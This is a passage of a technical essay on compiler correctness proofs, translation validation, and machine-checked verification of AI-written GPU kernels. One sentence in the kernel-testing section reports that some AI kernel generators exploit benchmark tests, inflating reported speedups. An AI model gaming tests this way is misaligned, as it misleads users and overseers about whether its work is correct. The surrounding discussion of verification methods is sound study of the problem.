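But that remark was about CompCert as it was in 2012. According to the project's release history, a July 2012 version added function inlining, which copies the body of a function into the places that call it, and a September 2019 version added a pass that turns some conditional statements into instructions with no branch. Both optimizations obscure the structure that made tracing feasible. The theorem covers them as fully as the earlier ones, so the case for trusting the compiler's output depends more on the proof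 as the compiler improves.

### Qualifying CompCert for nuclear emergency generators

The first detailed account of a certified product built with CompCert comes from the nuclear industry. MTU Friedrichshafen makes diesel engines that drive emergency generators in nuclear power plants. If the grid fails, these generators power the systems that control and cool the reactor. The engine's control unit has to hold the engine at the demanded speed, or keep it stopped if the operators require it.

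MTU had been using an ordinary compiler with its optimizations off, partly to preserve traceability. Kästner and colleagues report that new compiler bugs turned up from time to time, and each had to be evaluated and sometimes led to changes in the code and review checklists. Once the supplier stopped supporting a version, MTU could pay it to check whether newly found bugs also affected the old compiler, or pay to qualify a newer one.

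When MTU moved to CompCert, it did not ask the proof to support the whole case. It divided the path from source to executable into parts and gave each its own evidence:

| Part | Tool | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coding rules and undefined behaviour | RuleChecker and Astrée | Static analysis of all the source code |
| Preprocessing | GCC | A test suite fitted to the features MTU allows |
| Compilation | CompCert | The proof, plus a public test suite for the parts it does not cover |
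| Assembling and linking | GCC | A check of each executable by a tool called Valex |

Valex compares the finished executable with the assembly code that CompCert holds internally. For every function, it translates the machine instructions back into assembly and checks that each of CompCert's instructions matches one of them or a short sequence of them. It also checks that each variable has the right size and starting value, and that each name refers to the same memory address everywhere. This is again structural tracing, done by a program, and it works at this stage because assembling changes the code very little and the check doesn't have to follow an optimizer's rearrangements.

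MTU also had to qualify Astrée and Valex because it relied on their results. The proof strengthened the case for CompCert, but the compiler still had to meet MTU's general policy for critical tools, which requires evidence of a structured development process, a good record in use and successful validation. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, reports in *Formally verified compilation* that the compiler was qualified in 2017 under category A of IEC 60880, a standard for software in nuclear plants.

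Switching to CompCert was easy. MTU's programmers had to make only one language-related change to the source code, because they already used a small part of C, with mostly integer arithmetic and few type conversions. CompCert did not support a special instruction that the old compiler had accepted, so they also had to write some interrupt-handling code by hand in assembly, which CompCert's proof does not cover.

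The computed worst-case processor load fell by about 28%, and the program needed about 40% less stack, the memory that holds data for function calls in progress. Most of the gain came from fewer memory accesses. As at Airbus, the old compiler had been running without optimization, so the 28% reduction came from being able to optimize at all and doesn't show that CompCert optimizes better than its competitors. MTU's simulator tests found no sign of a compiler error either, but Kästner and colleagues, who include MTU and AbsInt staff and CompCert's original developers, concede that the tests used a very limited subset of C.

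Another nuclear supplier has since reduced the loss of speed. *Certified Translation in TXS Core* (Kreckel and Bérard, 2026) describes the software that Framatome uses to program reactor protection systems. Engineers draw diagrams of connected function blocks, a generator turns them into C, and CompCert compiles the C. The generated code may contain thousands of consecutive lines that each copy a few bytes. For this pattern, CompCert's code was about twice as large as GCC's and about half as fast.

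Bérard added an optimization that merges copies between neighbouring addresses into larger blocks, then splits the blocks into pieces that suit the processor. He proved it correct in Rocq, like the rest of CompCert's optimizations. In original code for a reactor protection system, the affected sections became 1.9 times smaller and faster, about the same improvement as with GCC. The change also replaced a complicated, unproved piece of the compiler with a much simpler one. Kreckel and Bérard still say that proving the translation correct cannot replace comprehensive validation of the finished system.

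### What aviation rules allow a proof to replace

Aviation rules have allowed such arguments since 2011, when DO-178C came out with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. Moy and Ledinot (2013) explain in *Testing or Formal Verification* that DO-333 lets developers replace some tests with proofs. The proof method must be sound, meaning it never reports a false property as true.

The rules are about the executable, but most proofs are about source code. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* cites paragraph FM.6.7.f of DO-333, under which an analysis of the source code can count for the object code if the developer shows that compilation preserves the property analyzed (called "property preservation").

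Before Airbus used CompCert, its engineers replaced unit tests with what they call unit proof for parts of the software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. They wrote down what each C function requires of its inputs and guarantees about its outputs, and a tool tried to prove that the code met this contract. The proof covered every input, but only for the C code, so the engineers also had to analyse the object code and the effects of the compiler's settings to check that the proved properties still held after compilation. CompCert's theorem can replace much of this analysis.

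Replacing tests also removes the coverage measurements that tests produce. DO-333 substitutes four other activities. Developers must show that:

- every requirement has a proof, and every assumption behind the proof is justified;
- the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and an input condition for every output;
- no output depends on an input that the design does not mention;
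- no code lacks a requirement.

Formal analysis can do much of the first three, but DO-333 explicitly calls for a review or some other non-formal analysis for the last. At Airbus, someone reads the source code to find parts that can never run. A verified compiler does not help with this, because it preserves code that no requirement calls for. Moy and Ledinot point out that formal methods also cannot find missing requirements.

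The other hurdle, besides property preservation, was tool qualification. DO-178C sorts tools into five qualification levels, and a companion document, DO-330, sets out the planning, testing and documentation that each level requires. The strictest level applies to tools, such as compilers, that could introduce an error into Level A software when no one checks their output. In 2013 Moy and Ledinot wrote that companies rarely qualified compilers because of the effort involved. Bedin França and colleagues had considered both qualifying CompCert and avoiding qualification by using automatic checks, based on the correctness proofs, that would show each compilation was correct.

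Airbus built its new development process around CompCert well before the compiler had a DO-330 qualification. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) says that using a formally verified compiler avoids the analysis tracing object code to source code that Level A usually requires. The proof directly replaces structural correspondence as the basis for trust. In AdaCore's study, analysts had to find and test the extra branches that a compiler generated for a single remainder operation. CompCert may also generate such branches, but its correctness theorem guarantees that they cannot cause observable behaviour that the source does not allow, so nobody has to find them.

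By late 2019 the process was mandatory for all new avionics software that Airbus developed in-house. *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2019) reports on the first three products, which together had 3,315 C functions. Engineers proved 98.5% of the functions against their contracts and tested the rest. About one function in ten needed hand-written statements about what stays true each time a loop repeats, and for 2.3% someone had to finish a proof interactively. The aviation authority had accepted the plans for these projects, which is not the same as accepting the finished evidence.

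Formal credit for using CompCert came in early 2026, on a computer for the ATR 42 and 72 regional turboprop airliners. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) describes it as the first time that developers of critical avionics software could claim certification credit for using a compiler under DO-178C, DO-333 and DO-330. The credit covers the compiler's preservation of properties from source code to object code, including optimized code. Proofs about the source can therefore replace some of the tests that would otherwise show that the executable meets its low-level requirements and handles abnormal inputs.

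AbsInt's announcement does not give the qualification level or list the evidence the authority required besides the proof. The CompCert project calls the qualification "a huge effort", which AbsInt carried out with guidance from Airbus. At MTU, the extra evidence had to cover preprocessing, the unproved parts of parsing, assembling, linking, and the absence of undefined behaviour. An aviation authority would have the same reasons to ask about these.

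Some testing on the real computer is compulsory whichever compiler is used. AbsInt's guide to the standards lists transient hardware faults and incorrect interrupt handling among the errors these tests are meant to find. CompCert's theorem assumes that the processor executes each instruction as the formal rules describe, so it does not apply to a processor that fails to do so.

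## Proving each translation correct after it has been made

CompCert's theorem covers only CompCert, while most software goes through GCC or LLVM, which are much larger and change constantly. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) puts LLVM at about 2.6 million lines of C++ and describes a proof of all of it as impractical. Someone who relies on such a compiler can instead ask for a proof about one compiled program. The compiler runs without any guarantee, and a second program, the validator, then tries to prove that this output refines this input. If it succeeds, it doesn't matter how the compiler arrived at the output. This method is called translation validation. Valex, which MTU used to compare executables with CompCert's assembly code, is a small example.

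### From a countdown program to the Linux kernel

Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed the method in *Translation Validation* (1998). They were working on a European project for safety-critical systems, where a code generator translated programs into C from SIGNAL, a language for systems that react continuously to their inputs. They decided against proving the generator correct because they would have to redo the proof after even a minor revision, and that tends to freeze a compiler's design.

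One of their example programs reads a number, counts down from it to 1 and then reads the next number. If the inputs are 3 and 5, it outputs 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 and so on. In SIGNAL, each output takes a single step. The generated C needs a round of several statements for the same step, and partway through the round its variables match no state of the SIGNAL program. At one line near the end of each round, the variables always match one, so the validator compares the two programs only there. The C code is correct if the SIGNAL program could have produced the sequence of states at that line.

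Pnueli and colleagues split the validator into two parts. An analyser searches for a proof and writes it out, or else produces a counterexample, a run where the two programs behave differently. A much simpler checker then determines whether the written proof is valid. They wanted the checker to be so simple that people could almost verify it by reading it, so people would still read some code, but it would be the checker's code instead of the generated code.

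That code generator did not optimize. *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) applied the method to GCC at its highest optimization level. The validator compared the program before and after each pass while GCC compiled its own source code and the Linux kernel. It was about 10,500 lines long, roughly the size of a single GCC pass, and made compilation about four times slower.

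The main problem was false alarms, where the validator could not prove that a correct translation was correct. The table gives the share of proof conditions that were left unproved when GCC compiled itself.

| Optimization | Conditions left unproved |
|---|---|
| Simplifying branches | 1.3% |
| Reusing repeated calculations | 3.5% |
| Improving loops | 3.2% |
| Assigning values to registers | 0.1% |
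| Reordering instructions | 0.01% |

Because a function has many conditions, even these small percentages meant that for some optimizations about one function in ten raised a false alarm that a person would have to investigate. Necula also ran the validator on two known GCC bugs. It flagged both, but in one case it also raised three false alarms in a program of only 100 lines.

### One proof for the tool or one for each output

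It is often much easier to show that one answer is right than that a system never gives a wrong one. *Designing Decision-Making Systems to Help Trust Their Answers*, an essay by a specialist in formal verification, compares the evidence for a single answer to an American tax return. The return shows its calculations, which involve only a few of the tax rules, so an auditor can check it with little work even if the taxpayer searched through many more rules to find the best result. Checking outputs also works for a compiler whose inner workings are unknown, such as Airbus's, and the supplier can change the compiler without invalidating anyone's proof.

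The drawback is that a run may end without a proof. Leroy explains that no validator can avoid this entirely, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether one preserves the behaviour of the other. A validator must therefore reject any translation it cannot prove correct. The essay's concern is with systems that have no safe default, such as an aircraft flying itself through bad weather when the evidence for its next decision fails the check. A failed check is less dangerous in compilation because it occurs on a developer's computer, and the developer can usually recompile the function with fewer optimizations. A proved compiler may also reject a program, so the two approaches differ only in how often this happens.

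An ordinary validator can also be wrong. Tristan and Leroy point out in *Formal Verification of Translation Validators* (2008) that a bug in the validator could hide a matching bug in the compiler. Validators are hard to test too, because correct translations are plentiful but a thorough collection of incorrect ones is difficult to assemble.

Their remedy is to prove the validator correct. Suppose a machine-checked proof shows that whenever the validator accepts a translation, the output refines the input. Developers can then build a new compiler that runs the old one, runs the validator on the result, and reports an error unless the validator accepts it. The new compiler is verified in the same sense as CompCert, even though nobody has proved anything about the old one. This is worthwhile if the validator is simpler than the compiler, as it often is.

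Tristan and Leroy applied this to instruction scheduling, which reorders instructions so the processor can work on several at once. Their validator runs each stretch of code symbolically, with expressions in place of numbers. For the two instructions z := x + y and t := z × y, it records that z ends as x₀ + y₀ and t as (x₀ + y₀) × y₀, where x₀ and y₀ are the starting values of x and y. If the original and reordered code produce the same expressions for memory and every register, they end in the same state.

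That test alone would accept a translation that replaces `x := 1` with `x := x / 0` followed by `x := 1`. Both versions leave the same final expression, but the new one crashes when it divides by zero. The validator therefore also lists every operation that could fail in each version, and accepts the new code only if everything on its list is also on the old code's list.

Tristan and Leroy's validators for two kinds of scheduling took one person-year and about 11,000 lines of Coq. The schedulers had no proof and were written in an ordinary programming language. The validators caught every error that Tristan and Leroy planted, along with a real bug in their first version of one scheduler. However, the test suite had only about a dozen programs, and on one of them, an encryption program, validation took about ten times as long as the scheduling. The validator compared expressions that can double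 in size with each instruction, and it did not take advantage of their repeated parts.

Later work extended the approach to much more aggressive optimizations. *Verified Validation for Affine Scheduling in Polyhedral Compilation* describes a validator, proved correct in Coq, for tools that rearrange nested loops. The validator works with CompCert and with Pluto, an existing loop optimizer.

### Searching for a counterexample to (x × 2) / 2 = x

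Many validators use a solver to search for a proof. A solver is a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. The validator generates a formula that is true exactly when refinement fails. Any values the solver finds are a counterexample, and if none exist, the translation is correct.

The formula depends on the exact definition of refinement. LLVM optimizes programs in an intermediate language that has two grades of undefined behaviour. Immediate undefined behaviour, such as division by zero, permits any outcome. Milder cases, such as an addition that overflows despite being marked as never overflowing, produce a value called poison. Arithmetic on poison gives more poison, which is harmless unless the program uses it in certain ways. Using it to decide a branch, for example, is immediate undefined behaviour. Poison lets the optimizer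 move a calculation out of a loop and run it early, even if the original program might never have reached it.

Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, define refinement between a source function (before optimization) and a target function (after it) in three clauses. For every input:

- if the source triggers immediate undefined behaviour, the target may do anything;
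- if the source returns poison, the target may return poison or any other value, but must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour;
- if the source returns a well-defined value, the target must return the same value and must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour.

For example, an optimizer might replace (x × 2) / 2 with x, where x is a signed 8-bit number from −128 to 127. The two expressions are equal in ordinary arithmetic. Suppose first that overflow wraps around, so there is no undefined behaviour and only the third clause matters.

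1. The validator writes the bits of x as x₇x₆x₅x₄x₃x₂x₁x₀, where x₇ gives the sign.
2. Doubling moves every bit one place to the left, drops x₇ and adds a zero, giving x₆x₅x₄x₃x₂x₁x₀0.
3. Halving this number moves the bits back to the right and repeats the sign bit, giving x₆x₆x₅x₄x₃x₂x₁x₀.
4. The target returns x itself. The two results differ only if x₇ and x₆ differ, so the solver looks for such a number.

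It might find 64, which is 01000000 in binary. Doubling 64 gives 128, which wraps to −128, and half of that is −64. The replacement is wrong whenever the first two bits differ, which happens for 128 of the 256 inputs.

| x | x × 2 after wrapping | Halved | Equal to x? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 126 | 63 | Yes |
| 64 | −128 | −64 | No |
| 127 | −2 | −1 | No |
| −64 | −128 | −64 | Yes |
| −65 | 126 | 63 | No |

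Now suppose overflow is undefined in the source, so the multiplication returns poison when it overflows. It overflows exactly when x₇ and x₆ differ. Under the second clause, the target may then return any value, including x. A counterexample would need x₇ and x₆ to be equal, so that the source is well defined, and also different, so that the results disagree. No number satisfies both conditions, so the replacement is a valid refinement. The opposite replacement, of x by (x × 2) / 2, would be wrong under this rule, because when x is 64, the source returns 64 but the target returns poison.

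Alive2, the tool that Lopes and Regehr introduced with their division example, does this for whole functions. It represents each value by two formulas, one for the value itself and one for whether it is poison, and separately records whether the function has triggered immediate undefined behaviour. Where two branches meet, it combines their results into one formula that gives one branch's value if the condition holds and the other's if it doesn't.

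### Bugs in tests that LLVM was passing

From 2019, Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own unit tests. They reported 47 new bugs, of which LLVM's developers had fixed 28 by the time the paper appeared. LLVM was already passing these tests because, as Lopes and Regehr explain, they usually check only a rough feature of the result. A test for replacing a division with a faster shift may check only that the output contains a shift instruction. Alive2 checks whether the output code behaves correctly for every input.

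Some of the bugs were ordinary mistakes, but others arose because LLVM's developers disagreed about what their language meant. The written description was vague about how one common instruction, which chooses between two values, should treat poison. Lopes and colleagues counted at least five possible readings and found that different parts of the compiler used different ones, which led to wrongly compiled programs. They had to explain the options to the developers and help them agree on one before anyone could say which parts of the compiler were wrong. The project led to eight changes in LLVM's language reference.

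Alive2 avoids the false alarms that were a problem for Necula's validator, but in exchange it misses some bugs. It checks each loop only up to a fixed number of rounds, so it misses any error that appears later. It does not check optimizations that work across functions, such as inlining, and it stops without a result when the solver takes too long. It also checks one bit width at a time. In the multiplication example, the argument about the first two bits works at any width of two bits or more, but Alive2 would have to check 8, 16 and 32 bits separately.

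This is a sensible choice for compiler developers, who would soon stop reading a tool's reports if they were often wrong. Someone deciding whether to accept a critical program can tolerate false alarms, but still needs other evidence for any loop that the tool checked for only a few iterations.

### The binary of the seL4 kernel

seL4 is a small operating system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its C code meets its specification. The proof originally stopped at the C code and did not cover GCC's translation of it. *Language-Parametric Compiler Validation with Application to LLVM* (2021) cites seL4 as an example of a project that needed a custom solution because ordinary compilers offer no formal guarantee.

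Researchers extended the proof to the binary in 2013. The Hasp Project's slides *Formal Verification of Compilers* outline this kind of method. Tools turn both the C code and the decompiled machine code into graphs in a common language, and the solvers Z3 and SONOLAR check that the graphs are equivalent.

When GCC compiled the kernel at its first optimization level, the researchers matched every function covered by the original proof, about 9,500 lines of C. At the second level they matched most of the kernel, but not all. At both levels the proof excluded hand-written assembly routines and the memory accesses that control hardware, as the original proof had. Rose and Bansal (2024) add in *Modeling Dynamic (De)Allocations of Local Memory for Translation Validation* that this work and similar projects assumed that programs never use a local variable's address, which ordinary C programs often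 do.

Even with these gaps, the result covers a real kernel compiled by unmodified GCC. Anyone who accepts the binary compiled at the first optimization level no longer has to trust the compiler for the matched functions, but still has to review or test the assembly routines.

### Proofs written by a language model

Liao and colleagues built Trivet to overcome Alive2's limits. It uses a language model, GPT-5.5, to write a proof that Lean then checks, instead of giving the whole problem to a solver.

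Trivet tries to prove refinement and to find a counterexample at the same time. For the refinement proof, an ordinary program states the theorem in Lean and splits it into cases according to the three clauses. It handles most of the undefined cases itself and leaves the model to prove that the target returns the right value and triggers no undefined behaviour of its own. For the counterexample, the model suggests inputs, and Lean computes and compares the two functions' results. Trivet reports whichever proof Lean accepts first. It also rejects a refinement proof if the model has changed the theorem or either function, left a step unproved or added an assumption, so a mistake by the model wastes time but cannot produce a false verdict.

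The tests used 148 transformations from LLVM's public repository, some of them rewritten to cover any width instead of a fixed one. Trivet proved all 74 valid transformations correct and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones, leaving one unsettled.

| Transformations | Number | Settled by Trivet | Settled by Alive2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, fixed width, no loop | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Invalid, fixed width, no loop | 30 | 30 | 29 |
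| Any width, no loop | 60 | 60 | Not supported |
| With a loop | 28 | 27 | Not compared |

The comparison overstates Alive2's weakness because Liao and colleagues chose half of the fixed-width cases to be hard for solvers. Alive2 took less than a second on each of the 15 easier valid cases, while Trivet typically took almost eight minutes, so it would be reasonable for a developer to try Alive2 first.

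One of the hard cases is the claim that (x / y) × y is never greater than x for unsigned 32-bit numbers, where the division rounds down. A person can see this from the definition of division, but the solver turns multiplication and division into a large circuit of true-or-false operations that hides the algebra, and Alive2 produced no answer after two hours. Trivet proved the claim in 339 seconds.

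In the case that Trivet could not settle, the translation replaces a loop that adds up n copies of x with the single multiplication x × n. The two agree for all ordinary numbers. But if x is poison and n is zero, the loop never uses x and returns 0, while the multiplication returns poison, which the third clause forbids. The model used up its five attempts without finding this counterexample.

The model produced 26 more proofs when the proof was divided up in advance than when it had to write everything from scratch. For the valid cases without loops that it solved both ways, the average cost was $1.47 with the prepared structure and $13.23 from scratch.

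So far Trivet handles only integer operations, with no memory accesses or floating-point numbers. It is also better suited to checking an optimizer's rules than to accepting a complete program. A proof that a rule is valid does not cover the C++ code in LLVM that decides when to apply the rule, and that code may contain a mistake.

### How validators match the parts of two programs

Refinement concerns only what a program does, so in principle a validator could ignore how the two programs are built. In practice, it usually has to match the parts of one program to the parts of the other before it can find a proof.

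In Necula's main example, a loop calculates g × i + 3 for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stores each result in an array. The optimizer replaces the multiplication with a running value r, which starts at 3 and grows by g each round. To prove the two loops equivalent for any number of rounds, the validator has to pair them up and find the condition that connects their variables, r = g × i + 3. The condition holds at the start, when i is 0 and r is 3. If it holds in one round, it holds in the next, because r + g = g × (i + 1) + 3.

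Necula's validator finds such pairs by comparing the branches in the two programs, and relies on every branch in the output being a copy of one in the input. It therefore fails on loop unrolling, where the compiler repeats the body of a loop several times to save jumps. Necula suspected that many of the unproved conditions for loops and repeated calculations came from pairing the wrong parts. He suggested that compilers should record how each branch in the output relates to the source, so that validation would not depend on guessing.

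Other validators rely on similarity too. Tristan and Leroy's simpler validator can compare the code block by block, because the kind of scheduling it checks never moves an instruction past a branch. Zuck, Pnueli and colleagues (2003) had to develop separate "permutation rules" for a class of optimizations that do not fit their general method.

All of this is structural correspondence, but it is used differently from traceability in avionics, where the mapping is the evidence and an engineer has to check it. A validator uses its mapping only as a guess to help it find a proof. If the guess is wrong, some condition cannot be proved and the validator rejects the translation. Nobody needs to inspect the mapping, because a bad one cannot make a sound validator accept a faulty program.

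Structure still limits which programs a validator can accept. If an optimizer rearranges a program too thoroughly, the result may be correct even though no one can find a proof. Developers who need every build to pass therefore have a reason to limit optimization, as Airbus did for the sake of tracing.

Researchers have been trying to loosen this limit. Rose and Bansal compare C functions with optimized assembly code without help from the compiler. Their validator builds a "product program", which runs both versions side by side and keeps their states related at chosen points. It can match several rounds of a source loop with one round of the compiled loop, which helps when the compiler has unrolled the loop or used instructions that process several array elements at once. The functions they tested were still small, with up to about 100 lines of C and 200 assembly instructions.

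The method restores some structure that the compiler removed. A local variable has an address in the source program, but the compiler may keep it in a register, which has no memory address. When that happens, the validator adds an imaginary memory allocation to its own copy of the assembly code to match the one in the source, leaving the real machine code unchanged. The method still requires both programs to make the same function calls and allocations in the same order.

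Trivet can handle a bigger difference between two programs, though only in a narrow class of cases. In one case, the source divides n by a, then repeatedly subtracts b from the result and counts the subtractions. The target has no loop and divides n by a × b. With n = 100, a = 3 and b = 5, the source starts from 33 and can subtract 5 six times, while the target divides 100 by 15 and also gets 6.

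No part of the target corresponds to a round of the loop, so the proof has to connect the loop to the target through arithmetic. The model found a suitable condition: the number of subtractions made so far plus the number still to come always equals the target's answer. In the example, the sum is 0 + 6 before the first subtraction, 1 + 5 after it, and so on. Trivet could request this specific kind of condition because every source function with a loop in its tests had only one loop and one exit. Liao and colleagues leave other loop structures to future work, since each needs its own conditions and its own proof plan.

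## Accepting code that an AI system wrote or optimized

Leroy could prove CompCert correct because people had designed each pass and could state what it had to preserve. Nobody can prove that a language model always writes correct code, because its behaviour comes from trained weights, it may answer the same request with a different program each time, and some of those programs are wrong. The remaining option is to check each program after the model writes it, as translation validation does for compilers.

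The check also has to be fast. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) point out in *LARK* that human reviewers cannot keep pace with an AI system that generates code. Tests and a second model acting as judge can, but neither guarantees that the code is correct.

Much of the recent work concerns GPU kernels. A kernel is a small program that a graphics processor runs on thousands of threads at once, each handling a different part of the data. Neural networks do nearly all their arithmetic in kernels. Most kernels have a short, readable definition in PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning, and that definition can serve as the specification.

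The kernels are rarely readable. Vu and Tan observe in *RACER* (2026) that a new kernel that is correct but slow is worthless, because one already exists. Most techniques that make a kernel faster also make it look less like the PyTorch definition.

### Kernels that pass their tests

Developers usually test a new kernel by running it and a trusted version on random inputs and comparing the results. Because computers round fractions to floating-point numbers, two correct kernels may give slightly different results, so the test has to allow a tolerance. Vu and Tan ran an automatic equivalence checker on 2,408 kernels from production libraries and found 82 bugs. By their count, an ideal test of this kind could have caught only 47 of them.

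| What the tests miss | Example |
|---|---|
| Rare input values | A function should set 0.5 to zero but keeps it, and random inputs almost never equal exactly 0.5 |
| Leftover memory contents | A sum starts from whatever the memory already holds, which is often zero during testing |
| Writes outside the output | A kernel writes past the end of its array when the length is not a multiple of the block size |
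| Errors below the tolerance | A kernel adds a small constant where it should subtract it |

The last example comes from a routine that rescales data by its variance v. An earlier step saves r = 1/√(v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. To recover v, the kernel should compute 1/r² − ε, but it computes 1/r² + ε, which equals v + 2ε. If v is 1 and ε is 0.00001, the answer is 1.00002, and a tolerance wide enough for ordinary rounding also accepts this error. Vu and Tan warn that such an error can build up over millions of training steps.

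AI kernel generators rely on the same kind of test as these libraries, which are not specifically AI-written. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) shows a kernel by GPT-4.1 that passed several rounds of tests despite containing a data race. In a data race, two threads use the same memory cell, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first. The kernel handles numbers in groups of four and gives any leftovers to the first thread of each block of threads, without making sure that only one block processes them. Nvidia's race detector also missed the race.

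The example is less serious than it sounds, because in the code as printed the blocks collide only if each has one or two threads, and the colliding threads write the same value. A proof covering every block size would still fail for this kernel.

Some generators also exploit the tests. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis of one benchmark in which leaving out the affected tasks cut the reported speedup from 3.13x to 1.49x.

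### How LARK checks a kernel

Zhang and colleagues built LARK, released in November 2026, to prove that a kernel computes the same function as its PyTorch definition. Most of the human work comes before anyone has generated a kernel:

1. Experts review a model of the GPU in Lean, covering its threads, registers and memories, along with a definition of every operation a kernel may use. They compare these definitions with a real GPU on random values. This happens once for each of three languages: Nvidia's PTX and CUDA, and AMD's HIP.
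2. A fixed translator reads the kernel into Lean. To catch misreadings, it prints the result back as text and compares that with the original, byte for byte. It refuses any kernel with an operation it does not know.
3. Lean checks a proof that the kernel has no data races.
4. An AI agent reorganizes the long list of instructions into loops and stages, and proves that this version behaves exactly like the original.
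5. Agents prove that the reorganized version computes the PyTorch function for every input. When Lean rejects a proof, its error messages go back to the agent for another attempt.

The resulting certificate is a set of Lean files that anyone can recheck without LARK. Fixed definitions generate the theorem from the task's list of inputs and outputs, so the agents cannot choose an easier statement to prove.

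Step 4 restores some structure that the optimized kernel lacks. As in the translation validators, this structure is only a guess, and the proof fails if the guess is wrong.

### A missing barrier in 300 lines

One of the kernels multiplies two matrices in 16 rounds. In each round, a group of 32 threads copies the next slice of each matrix into a small shared memory, multiplies the slices and adds the products to a running total. Each round ends with a barrier, an instruction that makes every thread wait until the others have reached the same point.

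Suppose someone leaves out that barrier. A fast thread may then start copying the next slice while a slower one is still reading the current slice. In this simplified case, a shared cell holds 3 in the current round and should hold 7 in the next:

| Step | With the barrier | Without it, if thread 1 runs ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thread 1 finishes reading and waits | Thread 1 finishes reading and writes 7 into the cell |
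| 2 | Thread 2 reads 3, as it should | Thread 2 reads 7, which is wrong |
| 3 | Thread 1 writes 7 for the next round | |

On a particular GPU, all the threads may happen to finish reading before any of them writes. Every test then passes, although PTX does not guarantee that order. A reviewer would have to notice one missing line among about 300 similar-looking ones.

LARK catches the error in step 3. Its model of the GPU runs the threads one after another, because no proof could practically cover every order in which thousands of threads might interleave. This simplification is valid only if the order makes no difference. LARK therefore divides the kernel into phases separated by barriers and requires a proof that, for any two threads j and k in a phase,

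- j and k never write to the same cell, and
- j never writes to a cell that k reads.

Without the barrier, the proof fails because the reads of one round and the writes of the next fall into the same phase. The counterexample consists of two threads and the cell where they conflict, which shows where the barrier belongs. Adding it there puts the reads and writes in different phases, and the proof succeeds.

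### What LARK could and could not prove

Zhang and colleagues asked four small language models to prove twelve generated kernels correct, each for a single operation. The best of the four, GLM 5.3, proved 10 of the 12 in PTX and in HIP, and 9 in CUDA. The two weakest proved only 3 in each language. The models failed because they ran out of attempts or budget. A larger model, Claude Opus 5.5, proved all five of the "fused" kernels, which combine several operations, while GLM 5.3 proved one.

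The proofs took a lot of computation. Opus 5.5 processed an average of 107 million tokens (short pieces of text) per fused kernel, roughly a thousand books' worth.

To test whether LARK would accept a faulty kernel, the researchers made 42 altered copies of kernels it had verified. Each had one harmful change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus sign or a barrier moved by one statement. LARK rejected all 42.

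LARK also verified nine of ten kernels from widely used open-source libraries. The tenth, from the llm.c project, contains a data race in which one thread reads an output cell while another may be writing to it. The kernel discards the value it read, so the race does no harm in practice. LARK rejects even harmless races because its method of running threads in sequence depends on there being no races.

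These ten theorems are about rewritten versions of the kernels that the libraries ship. The researchers put each kernel into a form LARK accepts, and in nine of the ten they also changed what it computes. In one matrix kernel, for example, they removed the step that unpacks compressed 4-bit weights. Someone deciding whether to accept an original kernel still has to judge whether the changes matter.

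The guarantee has two larger gaps. First, LARK treats all numbers as exact, so it proves nothing about rounding or overflow. With exact numbers, (a + b) / 2 is a correct average for every input, including 200 and 100, whose sum overflows an unsigned 8-bit integer. Second, LARK's model assumes unlimited memory and the theorem covers only the declared output, so a kernel could overwrite a neighbouring array and still receive a certificate.

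LARK also does not accept kernels that use asynchronous copies, atomic operations or 8-bit numbers. Recent GPUs offer several of these features for speed, so LARK often cannot handle the most aggressively optimized kernels. Zhang and colleagues expect to add such features one definition at a time.

### Exact numbers or floating-point numbers?

*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, October 2026) closes both gaps for simpler kernels. A language model writes a CUDA kernel for a PyTorch definition, then proves in Lean that the two agree on 32-bit floating-point numbers. A separate tool, VerCors, checks that the kernel has no data races and stays within its memory.

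The floating-point proof catches differences that disappear with exact numbers. Claude Opus 5 wrote a kernel that was supposed to replace negative numbers with zero, using the rule "if y < 0, return 0, otherwise return y". Floating-point arithmetic has two zeros, 0 and −0, which compare as equal, but 1/0 is +∞ and 1/−0 is −∞. Because −0 is not less than 0, the kernel returned −0 where PyTorch returns 0. Lean did not accept the kernel, and the model eventually found a version that handled both zeros correctly.

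Functions such as the exponential are harder, because their exact rounding depends on the hardware. Browne and colleagues leave the exponential undefined in Lean and use the same symbol for it in the specification and the kernel. A kernel that computes 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) matches its specification because both apply the same unknown function to the same number. The proof holds on real hardware only if PyTorch and the kernel use exponential functions that return identical results.

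Claude Opus 5 proved the floating-point equivalence for all 30 kernels in the study and passed both checks on 22. GPT-5.6 Terra passed both on 11. Each model had up to five valid attempts per kernel. Some rejections were due to missing information rather than a bad kernel. VerCors rejected one matrix kernel until the model stated the array sizes, then accepted the same code.

The Lean proof covers a sequential version of the CUDA kernel, which a fixed program produces from the original. People have to trust that program. The safety check also depends on conditions that the model writes, such as the array sizes. If these are stricter than necessary, the kernel is proved safe for fewer uses than its users may expect.

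Requiring floating-point equality is also too strict for many fast kernels, because they split sums among many threads, which changes the order of addition and can change the result. A 32-bit floating-point number cannot represent 16,777,217, so (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 gives 16,777,216, whereas 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) gives 16,777,218. A reordered sum that is correct in exact arithmetic can therefore fail the equality requirement, even if its floating-point answer is more accurate than the original's.

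Most users want a proved limit on how far the kernel's answer can be from the true one, and neither method provides that. Zhang and colleagues test the rounding on a real GPU instead. Combining proof and testing is still useful, because a proof with exact numbers would rule out mistakes like the v + 2ε error, however small, and the tests would then cover rounding.

ProofWright, the 2025 system by Chatterjee and colleagues, proves less about results but works on a broader set of kernels. Using VerCors, it proved that 74% of the AI-written kernels on the first level of a standard benchmark had no data races or out-of-bounds memory accesses. It could prove equivalence to the specification for only 14%, all of which process each number separately.

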